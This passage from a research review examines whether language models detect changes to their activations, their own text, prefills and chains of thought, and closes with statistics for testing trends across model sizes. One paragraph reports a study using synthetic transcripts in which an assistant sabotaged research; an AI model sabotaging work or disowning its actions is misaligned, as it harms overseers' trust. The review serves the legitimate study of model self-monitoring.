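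Training made far more difference. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was 98.3% accurate in the 32B model at the stronger setting, but the model's own answers were still at chance. Their accuracy reached 89.6% only in the finished base model, which was trained on trillions of tokens. If the larger models in a series were trained on more text, localization could improve with size for that reason alone.

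### A range of strengths for each model

The Qwen2.5 experiments suggested that the same injection strength may not suit every model. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by measuring a usable range of strengths for each of eight models with 8B to 36B parameters.

The experiment used two perturbations that carry no concept. Dropout sets a random share p of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers with standard deviation σ. The model read two sentences, with one of these perturbations applied during one sentence, and was then asked which sentence had been perturbed.

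The lower end of the range is the last strength at which the model still guesses. To find the upper end, they perturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question about their content, such as which was about animals. The range ends just before accuracy on these questions drops below 95%. For noise, it came out as follows:

| Model | Lowest σ | Highest σ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
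| Qwen3 14B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The highest usable noise levels differ across models by a factor of more than sixty. Even the two Qwen3 models' ranges overlap at only one noise level. At σ = 0.10, the 14B model is at the top of its range, while the 32B model still performs at chance. Both models reach 100% within their own ranges, but testing both at σ = 0.10 would suggest that localization gets worse with size.

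The easy questions also test whether a perturbation draws the model toward the perturbed sentence whatever the question, which forced choice alone doesn't rule out. The perturbed sentence was the wrong answer in half of these trials, so a model drawn to it would have scored about 50%. Actual accuracy was above 95%.

A model might also find the perturbed sentence by noticing that it seems improbable. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect injected concepts partly through this kind of inference and partly through direct access to their internal states. But Fornasiere and colleagues found that most models did not assign perturbed sentences a lower probability, so such inference can't fully explain their results.

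All eight models reached at least about 80% on localization, and most scored perfectly at some perturbation strength. With scores this close to the maximum, the test could hardly have revealed a trend with size. It would need more sentences, shorter sentences or weaker perturbations to distinguish the models.

The same researchers also showed the models a single sentence and asked whether they had perturbed it. Without a perturbation, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest usable noise level, most said yes at least 95.9% of the time. A general push toward yes can't explain these high rates, because in the controls, every model said yes at most 17.1% of the time to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

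Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3.1 32B did worse on the yes-or-no question. The OLMo model located perturbations very well but rarely said "yes". Preference training had made it more likely to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, but had not reduced its sensitivity to the perturbation. In a comparison of models by size with this one as the largest, accuracy would dip on the yes-or-no test but not on localization.

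### A null result from 0.5B to 15B

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no sign that models can report such changes. Eight models from seven developers worked on ordinary benchmark questions while Ferrara altered their activations at layer 16 in one set of runs and left them unaltered in a matching set. The models then reported whether their computation had been altered.

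| Model | Parameters | Usable pairs of runs | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5B | 10 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2B | 74 | 0.37 | 0.527 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6B | 94 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0B | 56 | −0.09 | 0.482 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2B | 88 | 0.53 | 0.511 |
| GLM-4 9B | 9.4B | 86 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4 | 14.7B | 88 | −0.07 | 0.489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 14.8B | 12 | −0.43 | 0.417 |

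None of these scores is good evidence of detection. Gemma's d′ of 0.53 comes from only 2 yes answers in 88 altered runs and none in the unaltered runs. The scores also provide little evidence about the effect of model size, because the smallest model failed to give a readable answer in more than 80% of runs and one of the two largest often ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

The study's main result, an AUROC of 0.5007, comes from a larger experiment with 11,216 pairs of runs on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. An equivalence test puts the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. This limit is very tight, but it applies only to two models of nearly the same size.

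The limit is tight partly because the models' answers hardly varied. The reported limits imply a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points for the AUROC. It would have been about 0.3 points if both models had said yes at random half the time. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 with no sampling error, even if it could have located the change in a forced choice. The result therefore shows that the answers are useless for detecting the change, but the models may still have information about it.

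Ferrara tested for that information with a linear probe. At layer 16, the probe distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At the deeper layers tested, it made no errors on its 48 test cases. As a positive control, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report changes of this kind. The copy was right on all 100 altered runs, which used vectors it had not seen in training, and on all 100 unaltered runs. Its d′ of 5.15 is the highest value the formula can give with that many trials. The test can therefore register detection when a model reports it.

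In all 190 runs with a readable answer, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B said that nothing had changed. Its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.86 in unaltered runs and 0.62 in altered ones. Confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). This was the strongest of eight such results, with no correction for multiple comparisons. The alteration may also have lowered the model's confidence in everything. A control like the factual questions for Llama could test this, for example by asking the altered model how sure it is that Paris is in France.

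### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the questions asked. Neither Ferrara nor Hahami and colleagues found any real sign of yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B. The positive results for that model come from asking which sentence changed, with unaltered sentences in the same prompt for comparison. For localization, Ferrara asked which layer had changed, and models declined to answer in 967 of 1,184 altered runs. There is little reason to expect a model to be able to identify its own layers by number, whereas the sentences are in its prompt.

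The layer at which the change is made is another likely cause of the uneven results. At layer 16, Llama 3.1 8B couldn't even locate an altered sentence, at least at the strengths that Hahami and colleagues tried. Layer 16 is two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 0.5B but only one-third of the way through the DeepSeek model, so the test was not equivalent across the eight models. Ferrara tried other depths in three models, but none earlier than layer 8.

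But depth can't be the full explanation. Ferrara's trained model reported changes at layer 16 perfectly, so enough layers remained after it to turn the signal into an answer. The ordinary model hadn't learned to do this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar gap between a 32B Qwen model's activations and its written answers.

The kind and strength of the change also matter. GLM-4 9B answered yes in about 5% of unaltered runs and 7% of altered ones, but in 38% of runs in which Ferrara added a random vector instead. The model may have detected the random vector, or the vector may have pushed it toward answering yes. Only control questions could distinguish these explanations. Either way, a null result for one kind of change need not hold for another. Fornasiere and colleagues also perturbed every layer, at strengths fitted to each model.

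The answer format can determine the result. Qwen3 14B was among the five models that detected perturbations well when the researchers supplied the words "the answer is" and read the next token. Ferrara let the same model write up to 128 tokens, and it usually ran out while still reasoning. Only 5 of its 384 runs gave a usable response, and Ferrara left the model out of the results.

Size may still explain some of the difference on yes-or-no questions. The five models that did well in Fornasiere and colleagues' study all have at least 14 billion parameters, while most of the models Ferrara tested have fewer than 10 billion. But Phi-4, with nearly 15 billion, did no better than chance in Ferrara's test, and two of the three weak models in Fornasiere and colleagues' study have more than 30 billion.

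## Noticing that one's own text was changed

An experimenter can also change a model's text instead of its activations. A chat model generates each new token from the text so far, including its own answer, so anyone who controls the software can swap a word in that answer and let the model continue. The change is visible in the text, so a model could notice it by reading. Experimenters don't have to choose a layer or injection strength for these tests, which removes two major causes of disagreement among the activation experiments, but the results are still uneven across model sizes.

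### One word replaced throughout an answer

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open models 100 simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it, and the model continued from the altered text. The replacements were 100 everyday nouns, such as "canoe" and "scarf", and the phrase "Mandela effect", the popular name for a false memory that many people share. Pairing every question with every replacement gave 10,100 trials per model. Cetoli did not ask the models whether they had noticed anything, so a bias toward answering yes could not inflate the results.

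Three language models acted as a jury. They were told which word the software had swapped, and they decided by majority vote whether each of four labels applied to an answer. An answer was "flagged" if it remarked that a word was odd, "corrected" if it still answered the question correctly, "derailed" if it became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and "switch aware" if it stated that one word had replaced another. An answer could have several labels.

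An answer could count as flagged even if the model did not realize that someone had changed its text. When the software made Qwen2.5 72B write "Rowboat" after giving the number of days in a week, the model apologized and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Qwen2.5 14B blamed a similar oddity on a typo in the user's question. Both answers counted as flagged. No model earned the strictest label, switch aware, in more than 1.3% of its answers, and the overall rate was below 0.1%, so that label is almost useless for comparing sizes.

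The benchmark includes three sizes of Qwen2.5 and five of Gemma 4:

| Model | Flagged, everyday nouns | Flagged, "Mandela effect" | Corrected, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46% | 78% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 25% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45% | 10% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2% | 4% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4% | 5% | 32% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2% | 24% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 2% | 36% |
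| Gemma 4 31B | 9% | 3% | 47% |

As model size increases in Qwen2.5, flagging of everyday nouns falls and then recovers, while flagging of "Mandela effect" falls steeply at both steps. In Gemma 4, the 31B model flags the most nouns, but the 12B model flags "Mandela effect" far more often than any of the others. The share of corrected answers falls with size in Qwen2.5 and mostly rises in Gemma 4.

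Cetoli found no clear correlation between parameter count and noticing the swap, and considers model family a stronger predictor. The five models that flagged the swap most often, at 33% to 46%, were the three Qwen2.5 models and two DeepSeek models built on Qwen2.5. The two DeepSeek models had similar rates despite their different sizes, with 46% for the 7B model and 42% for the 32B. Llama 3.3 70B came next at 14%. Phi-4, about the same size as Qwen2.5 14B, flagged 1%.

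### Why 10,100 trials do not settle the shape

The trials are far from independent. The models always wrote their most probable next token, so a model should begin its answer to a question the same way in all 101 trials, up to the first "the". Cetoli excluded trials in which that word never appeared. These were 8.0% of trials for Qwen2.5 32B and 6.0% for the 72B model, as one would expect if eight and six whole questions had dropped out.

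If the roughly 9,000 remaining trials per model were independent, the 13-point drop from Qwen2.5 14B to 32B would be about 18 standard errors. If all trials on the same question came out alike, each model would in effect have only about 90 trials, and the drop would be less than two standard errors. Clustered standard errors, which treat the trials on one question as a group, would show where the drop falls between these extremes. The rise from Gemma 4 26B-A4B to 31B would be about 2.5 standard errors even if all trials on the same question came out alike.

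The "Mandela effect" results don't have this problem, because each model received the phrase only once per question. The drop from 78% to 25% is about eight standard errors and the drop from 25% to 10% is nearly three, so the decline for this phrase is probably real. More trials with the same nouns would therefore not make the two Qwen2.5 curves agree. The nouns are all household objects and small vehicles, and the benchmark excludes foods and animals by design, so other kinds of words might produce a curve different from both.

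Cetoli ran the 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models, but not the 14B, in compressed 4-bit versions to fit them on one 48 GB graphics card, so any change from 14B to 32B may reflect compression as well as size. The 32B and 72B models are easier to compare because both were compressed. From the smaller to the larger, flagging rises by 12 points with nouns and falls by 15 with the phrase. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the two largest Gemma 4 models would not fit on the card either, so they were probably compressed too.

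Using a single trigger word also affects the models unequally. The share of trials in which Qwen2.5 never wrote "the" fell from 10.7% at 14B to 8.0% and then 6.0% in the larger models, so the software could alter more of their answers. Longer answers may also contain more swaps, which would give a model more chances both to remark on them and to lose track of what it was writing. All 19 models received the same prompt template, which may suit some better than others. Some models with a reasoning mode may need a special template to activate it.

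The jury judged only altered answers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The jurors knew about the swap and might have read a vague remark as a reaction to it, though few models would mention a typo in an unaltered answer about the capital of France. The three jurors were also among the models tested. Majority voting limits any favouritism, but Cetoli notes that human labels for at least some answers would be better.

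### Surprise without a report

Cetoli also measured how the swaps affected the models' predictions. The surprisal of a token is

s = −ln p(token | preceding text),

so a token that the model considered unlikely has a high surprisal. For each swap, Cetoli averaged this over the next eight tokens, leaving out the inserted word itself, and subtracted the average for the model's unaltered answer to the same question. The difference was positive for all 19 models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.54 nats. A rise of 0.18 nats, the figure for Qwen2.5 14B, means that the tokens were typically about 16% less probable.

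The size of the rise poorly predicted how often a model flagged a change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise (0.54 nats) but flagged only 13% of its answers. Mistral Small 24B had the second largest (0.40 nats) and flagged 3%. Across the three Qwen2.5 sizes, the rise was almost constant (0.18, 0.16 and 0.16 nats), while flagging dropped and then recovered. In Gemma 4, the rise peaked at 0.29 nats in E4B. It was only 0.10 nats in the 31B model, which flagged the most nouns.

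Cetoli concludes that every model registers the swap internally but hardly any can say what happened. However, a rise in surprisal after the swap is no evidence that a model distinguishes its own words from inserted ones, because a misplaced word makes the following text harder to predict whoever wrote it. The baseline may also inflate the rise. Every altered stretch begins where the model wrote "the", and the word after "the" may be harder to predict than the average word even in a normal answer. Cetoli acknowledges that a more thorough comparison would continue the altered and unaltered versions from the same point.

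*From Simulation to Enaction* found that the extra certainty models show when reading their own text grows with model size. This extra certainty is better evidence that models respond differently to their own text. One might expect their verbal reports of altered text to draw on this signal and improve as it grows.

Llama 3.1 70B, the one model examined, apparently judges whether it wrote a text by comparing what it had intended to write with what is there. Researchers gave it an open request, such as to think of a food and explain what makes it interesting, and then asked whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When the model had answered freely, it correctly said no. When the researchers then overwrote its stored record of the request with the record of a more specific one, such as a request to describe haggis, it said yes. This happened for all eight topics tested,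 although for some it depended on when they made the change.

The researchers also split the effect of such a change into two parts. The part along the model's internal representations of surprise and uncertainty left its verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the full effect. The verdict therefore does not depend on the signal that grows with size, at least in this model. Song and colleagues found a similar separation in grammar, where models' answers revealed nothing special about their own probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that smaller models struggle with explicit judgements, and that more capable models, even when they judge accurately, may use different knowledge from what they use to write. Measured surprisal could then rise smoothly with size while verbal reports followed a different curve.

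### Different questions for each model

Tests that use a model's own preferences are also difficult to design because preferences differ between models. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied prefills, which are text that someone else places in the model's side of a conversation. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games, and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. They then inserted text arguing for or against that choice, let the model continue, and asked whether it had written all the earlier text on its side of the conversation.

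Wang and colleagues required at least 327 usable questions per model, and only eight of the 22 models that accepted prefills met that minimum. The number of questions kept ranged from 346 for DeepSeek V3 to 673 for Gemini 3 Flash, and the questions themselves differed between models. They therefore warn that the models' scores are not directly comparable.

A made-up example shows how such filtering can create a trend. Suppose two models each detect 60% of the prefills on questions where they have strong preferences and 20% on the rest. After filtering, the small model has 300 questions of the first kind and 50 of the second, so it detects 54% overall. The large model has more settled preferences and is left with 300 of the first kind and 350 of the second, so it detects 38%. Detection appears to fall with size even though the two models do equally well on each kind of question.

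In comparisons across model sizes, the filter may distort detection less than resistance, which is Wang and colleagues' term for a model's tendency to return to its original preference. When they grouped questions by how consistently Claude Opus 4.5 answered them, its detection rate stayed essentially flat, but its resistance rose steeply with consistency.

Restricting the comparison to questions kept for every model would remove the problem but leave less data. Of the 1,527 questions, 494 were kept for Claude Haiku 4.5, 578 for Sonnet 4.5 and 652 for Opus 4.5. If stable preferences were independent across the three models, only about 80 questions would be common to all of them. The real overlap is probably larger, since the models likely share some preferences.

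These three models, from Anthropic's smallest product tier to its largest, are the only ones among the eight that resemble a model ladder. Wang and colleagues compared them on inserted text rewritten in absurd styles, with these detection rates:

| Model | Pirate speech | Capitals and exclamation marks | Cute internet speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
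| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |

Sonnet, the middle tier, is best at noticing changes to its text in every style. A general tendency to disown text can't explain this, since Sonnet disowned at most 4% of its unaltered text. The gap between Haiku and Opus depends almost entirely on the style, with Haiku trailing by 69 points with capitals and one point with internet speech. Wang and colleagues caution that such extreme styles may lead a model to role-play, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary text.

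In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which the assistant's earlier turns included serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research, and let the models continue. Haiku acknowledged unprompted that the earlier actions were wrong in about 38% of cases, Sonnet, the middle tier, in 17%, and Opus in 48%. They attribute much of the pattern to release date, since Haiku is newer than Sonnet. Opus is newer still, so the rates rise with release date. However, the experiment tested whether models admit that an action was wrong, not whether they notice that they never took it.

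The wording of the question can also change which of two model sizes scores higher. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own transcripts of programming work from other models' with 80.0% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on its own transcripts and on others'), and Sonnet 4.5 with 71.0%. When the question invited the model to reason first, Opus scored 52.2% and Sonnet 81.3%. Each model scored higher than the other on two of the four wordings tested. Some models were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work had succeeded, so their apparent self-recognition could depend on how good the other models are at programming.

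### The same conversations for every model

Wang and colleagues ran a further experiment in which 14 models saw the same material. It used 198 existing conversations, and in most trials the researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another source. The models rated how likely it was that someone had inserted the turn, guessed where it came from, and listed the sentences that seemed foreign. Three pairs of models allow a comparison between a smaller and a larger model of the same generation:

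| Smaller and larger model | AUROC | d′ | Source guessed correctly | Sentence score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 0.505, 0.583 | −0.04, 0.10 | 1.5%, 60.9% | 0.377, 0.368 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 0.360, 0.434 | −0.55, −0.36 | 15.3%, 2.7% | 0.545, 0.361 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 0.761, 0.748 | 0.70, 0.99 | 75.1%, 67.3% | 0.169, 0.070 |

The larger model does better in all three pairs by d′, in two by AUROC, in one at guessing the source, and in none at finding the sentences. The 0.013 AUROC difference between Sonnet and Opus is too small to distinguish from chance, but the choice of measure clearly has a larger effect than that.

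Some of these measures reward habits. About 85% of the trials contained an inserted turn, so a model that always called the turn original would guess the source correctly about 15% of the time, which is what GPT-4o mini scored. The sentence score has the opposite bias. F1 combines precision, the share of listed sentences that really were inserted, with recall, the share of inserted sentences that the model listed:

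F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The researchers calculated this score only for turns they had replaced entirely, so every sentence in them was foreign. A model that lists every sentence scores 1. A model that correctly lists one sentence out of 13, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in a published example, scores 0.14. The smaller models' lead may therefore show only that they list more sentences.

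Both models in the GPT-4o pair have AUROCs below 0.5, which means they tended to rate inserted turns as less suspicious than original ones. GPT-4o's higher score is only closer to chance, so it is not evidence that the larger model can detect the insertions.

Every model is given the same conversations, but none of the tested models wrote the original turns as part of these conversations. The task is therefore to spot a turn that doesn't fit with the rest, not to recognize a change to one's own text. The preference test is closer to self-report, but it gives each model different questions. Neither test provides a clean comparison of self-knowledge across model sizes.

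### Changed reasoning, and whose text it was

Models do little better with their own written reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered the chain of thought in half of their trials and asked each model whether anyone had changed it. Accuracy was usually close to the 50% expected from guessing, even after drastic changes. In early trials without a warning that changes were possible, the models did no better than chance. These results fit with two other findings: Cetoli's benchmark showed almost no switch awareness, and Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of ordinary continuations mentioned tampering.

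The four models came from four developers and ranged from 117 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, so the study contains no comparison within a family. No model was consistently the most accurate. When told that a step had changed and asked to find it, GPT-OSS-120B located an irrelevant inserted sentence 42.5% of the time and Qwen3-235B did so 89.5% of the time. These were the two smallest models, and the two larger models scored between them.

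The near-chance results are not very precise, because each model attempted each question only once, on sets of 198, 200 and 30 questions. A score must reach about 57% on 200 questions, or about 68% on 30, to differ significantly from guessing. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement with model size.

Napa and colleagues also tested whether models know their own reasoning better than other models' reasoning. On 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no model was significantly better at detecting changes to its own reasoning, and some scored higher on other models' reasoning. This suggests a general ability to spot oddities. However, 200 questions could be too few to detect an advantage of nearly 10 points, and the instructions differed because the models were told when the reasoning came from another model.

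A tighter control keeps the text identical and changes only whose turn it appears in. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

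This ratio removes much of the effect of general ability from comparisons across model sizes. If a small model recovers from 20% of errors in its own turn and 40% of errors in the user's turn, and a larger model recovers from 40% and 80%, the larger model corrects itself twice as often, but both have a blind spot of 50%.

Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, and Tsui describes it as consistent across families and sizes. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. The models could evidently recognize most of these errors but did not check their own text for them. A model can correct an error without noticing that someone inserted it, so even a model with no blind spot might fail to detect the edit.

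## Statistics for a trend across a handful of sizes

Take an invented family of five models whose true accuracy on some self-report test is 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%, from smallest to largest. Each model answers about 250 questions, so each measured score has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two neighbouring scores has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points, twice the gain that it is supposed to reveal. The chance that the larger of two neighbours scores lower is

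Φ(−2/4.24) ≈ 0.32,

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. Over four steps, a researcher should expect 1.3 reversals. All five scores come out in the right order only about one time in eight, so a family that improves with perfect regularity will usually produce a curve with at least one dip.

If k models were equally good, every order of their scores would be equally likely, so the scores would rise at every step with probability 1/k!. That is 1 in 6 for three sizes, 1 in 120 for five and 1 in 720 for six. A perfect rise is therefore weak evidence of a trend across three sizes and strong evidence across six. The number of dips is much less informative, because five equally good models would show 2 on average, not many more than the 1.3 expected from the family that truly improves.

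Suppose one run of the test gives 60, 65, 61, 69 and 67. These scores are the example for the statistical tests below.

### Five sources of noise

Scores vary with the questions that happen to be in the test, the wording of the prompt, the random choices a model makes while writing (decoding), the judge that grades the replies, and the training run that produced the model. If these sources are independent, their variances add:

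σ² = σ²(items) + σ²(wording) + σ²(decoding) + σ²(judge) + σ²(training run).

The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), includes only the variation from items and decoding. A researcher who uses one prompt, one judge and one model of each size cannot estimate how much results vary across prompts, judges or models of the same size.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove decoding noise. At temperature zero, a model chooses its most probable token every time, which can increase the variance between questions. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, temperature zero changes each chance above one half to 1 and each chance below it to 0. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it.

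A researcher can separate the effect of wording from decoding noise by varying one at a time. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design in which each model answers every question with 10 random seeds in one wording, and then in 30 wordings at temperature zero. The spread of the first set of answers measures decoding noise, and the spread of the second measures the effect of wording.

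Many self-report tests rely on another language model to judge replies. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), four commercial judges graded the same material repeatedly at temperature zero. The steadiest judge changed its verdict on 0.13% of items and the least steady on 5% to 10%. Replacing the judge had a larger effect than running it again. Of 15 head-to-head orderings of models, 12 stayed the same in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 stayed the same across all judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, scores also varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. A small standard error from repeated grading by one judge can therefore hide a large disagreement between judges about what counts as success.

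### Shared questions, related questions and sample size

When two models answer the same questions, a researcher can subtract their scores question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the item noise cancels. If the two models' scores correlate at r, Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B).

With r = 0.5, the standard error for one step of the invented ladder falls from 4.2 to 3 points. That value of r is realistic, since Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that a paired difference usually has about the same standard error as a single model's score. Even with pairing, each 2-point step in the ladder has a 25% chance of appearing reversed, and the expected number of reversals falls only from 1.3 to 1.

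Averaging several answers to each question also removes decoding noise. Wang found that decoding usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so pairing and averaging work well together. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired difference between two models that each solve about half the questions must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

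These figures concern differences that a test would just call significant. A researcher planning an experiment needs to know how many questions would detect a given difference reliably. For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of independent questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For a rise from 40% to 45%, the formula gives

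7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530.

Pairing with r = 0.5 halves that to about 765. In the invented ladder, detecting the step from 64% to 66% would take about 8,900 unpaired questions per model, while detecting the whole rise from 60% to 68% would take only about 560. So an experiment can be large enough to show that a family improves with size but far too small to show between which sizes the improvement occurs.

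Miller works through an example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With one answer per question, the smallest difference that a paired test can detect with 80% power is 13.2 points, and with ten answers it is 7.5. (The example slightly understates the benefit of pairing. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance between questions instead of cutting it by a third, which would make the figures 12.9 and 6.8.)

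All of these calculations assume independent questions. Self-report tests often break this assumption by using the same concept, passage or question many times. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding the products of deviations within each group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_{i≠j} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄),

where s_ic is the score on item i of group c and s̄ is the overall average. If scores in the same group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

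When items come in groups of m and scores within a group correlate at ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the 250 trials in the invented ladder are 25 concepts tested ten times each, with ρ = 0.3. The standard error of each score then grows by a factor of 1.9, from 3 points to almost 6.

With very few groups, even a clustered standard error is unreliable, and a permutation test is safer. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses one to judge which of two models is larger. It reduces the results for each text to one difference between the models, then flips the signs of these differences in every possible way to see how often chance would produce a result at least as strong. With J groups there are 2^J ways to flip the signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2^J, or about 0.06 for four groups. The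 concept-injection experiment with 24,600 trials used only four concepts, so under this test no difference between two of its models could be significant at the 5% level as a claim about concepts in general.

Pairing also works for AUROC and calibration error, which can't be calculated from a single question. The researcher uses the bootstrap, drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all the models' answers to each question together, and recalculating the measure for every model. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference between two models varies.

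### Testing for a trend

A trend affects all the scores, so testing each step separately wastes information. The simplest alternative is to fit a straight line to the scores, treating the sizes as evenly spaced. For the example scores of 60, 65, 61, 69 and 67, the slope is 1.8 points per step with a standard error of 0.95, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06. If the true slope is 2 points per step, this test detects it 56% of the time, compared with 47% for a test of only the smallest and largest models.

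A straight line poorly describes a curve that levels off. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test assumes only an order. Each pair of results from different sizes counts as +1 if the larger model scored higher and −1 if it scored lower. The one-sided p-value is the share of random arrangements that give a total at least as high as the observed one. In the example, eight of the ten pairs rise and two fall, for a total of 6. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 give a total of 6 or more, so the p-value is 0.12. This is higher than the slope test's one-sided 0.03 because this version uses only the order of the five scores, not the distances between them.

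With one score at each of three sizes, this test cannot reach the 5% level, because even a perfect order gives a p-value of 0.17. With four sizes, only a perfect order reaches it. Training more models at each size helps considerably. For example, with two models at each of three sizes, the p-value is 1/90, or about 0.011, if every larger model beats every smaller one.

Page's test suits the more common case, in which the same models take several sets of questions. It ranks the sizes within each set, adds up the ranks R_i for each size i across the sets, and calculates

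L = Σ i × R_i.

With three sizes and four sets, L has a maximum of 56, which occurs when the scores rise with size on every set. Chance gives 54 or more about 2.5% of the time, so the trend can still be significant if two neighbouring sizes are swapped on two of the four sets. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) applied a related test to models trained at three levels of one setting, with four subject areas as the sets. The expected order was significant in 9 of 10 comparisons, so three levels can be enough when the sets agree.

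But agreement between sets of questions supports a conclusion only about those three models. If the middle one had an unlucky training run, it could do badly on every set. To conclude that size caused the trend, a researcher needs more sizes, more runs or more families. In Cacioli's battery, the rising, falling and flat families of three each have too few models for their order alone to establish an effect of size.

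### Testing for a dip

Accuracy can fall from one size to the next even when the overall upward trend is significant. If four models of increasing size scored 50, 60, 55 and 70 percent on a million questions each, a slope test would find a highly significant upward trend, but the drop at the third size would also be significant. To test for a drop, a researcher compares the fit of the best curve that never falls with that of a curve through every score.

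The best curve that never falls comes from isotonic regression. Wherever a score is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no fall remains. The example scores of 60, 65, 61, 69 and 67 become 60, 63, 63, 68 and 68. The misfit is the sum of the squared changes, in units of the standard error:

(2² + 2² + 1² + 1²) / 3² = 1.1.

The researcher then runs a bootstrap, generating many new sets of scores from a true curve that never falls, adding noise of the right size, and calculating the misfit for each set. A flat curve is the most cautious choice because it produces the most accidental dips. With five models that have the same true score, the misfit would be 1.1 or more about 69% of the time, so the two dips in the example are no evidence that the true curve falls.

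Three sizes can reveal a large dip. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, a model must score about 9 points below its smaller neighbour for the dip to be significant at the 5% level. Three sizes cannot show whether a dip is part of a U or the start of a zigzag. A non-significant result also does not show that the true curve rises, because a test this small would usually miss a real dip of 4 points.

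### Many comparisons and claims of flatness

Five sizes give ten pairs to compare. If all five models were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, at least one difference would look significant about 29% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the invented ladder, it raises the smallest significant difference from 8.3 to 11.9 points. A single trend test that the researcher chose in advance doesn't need this correction.

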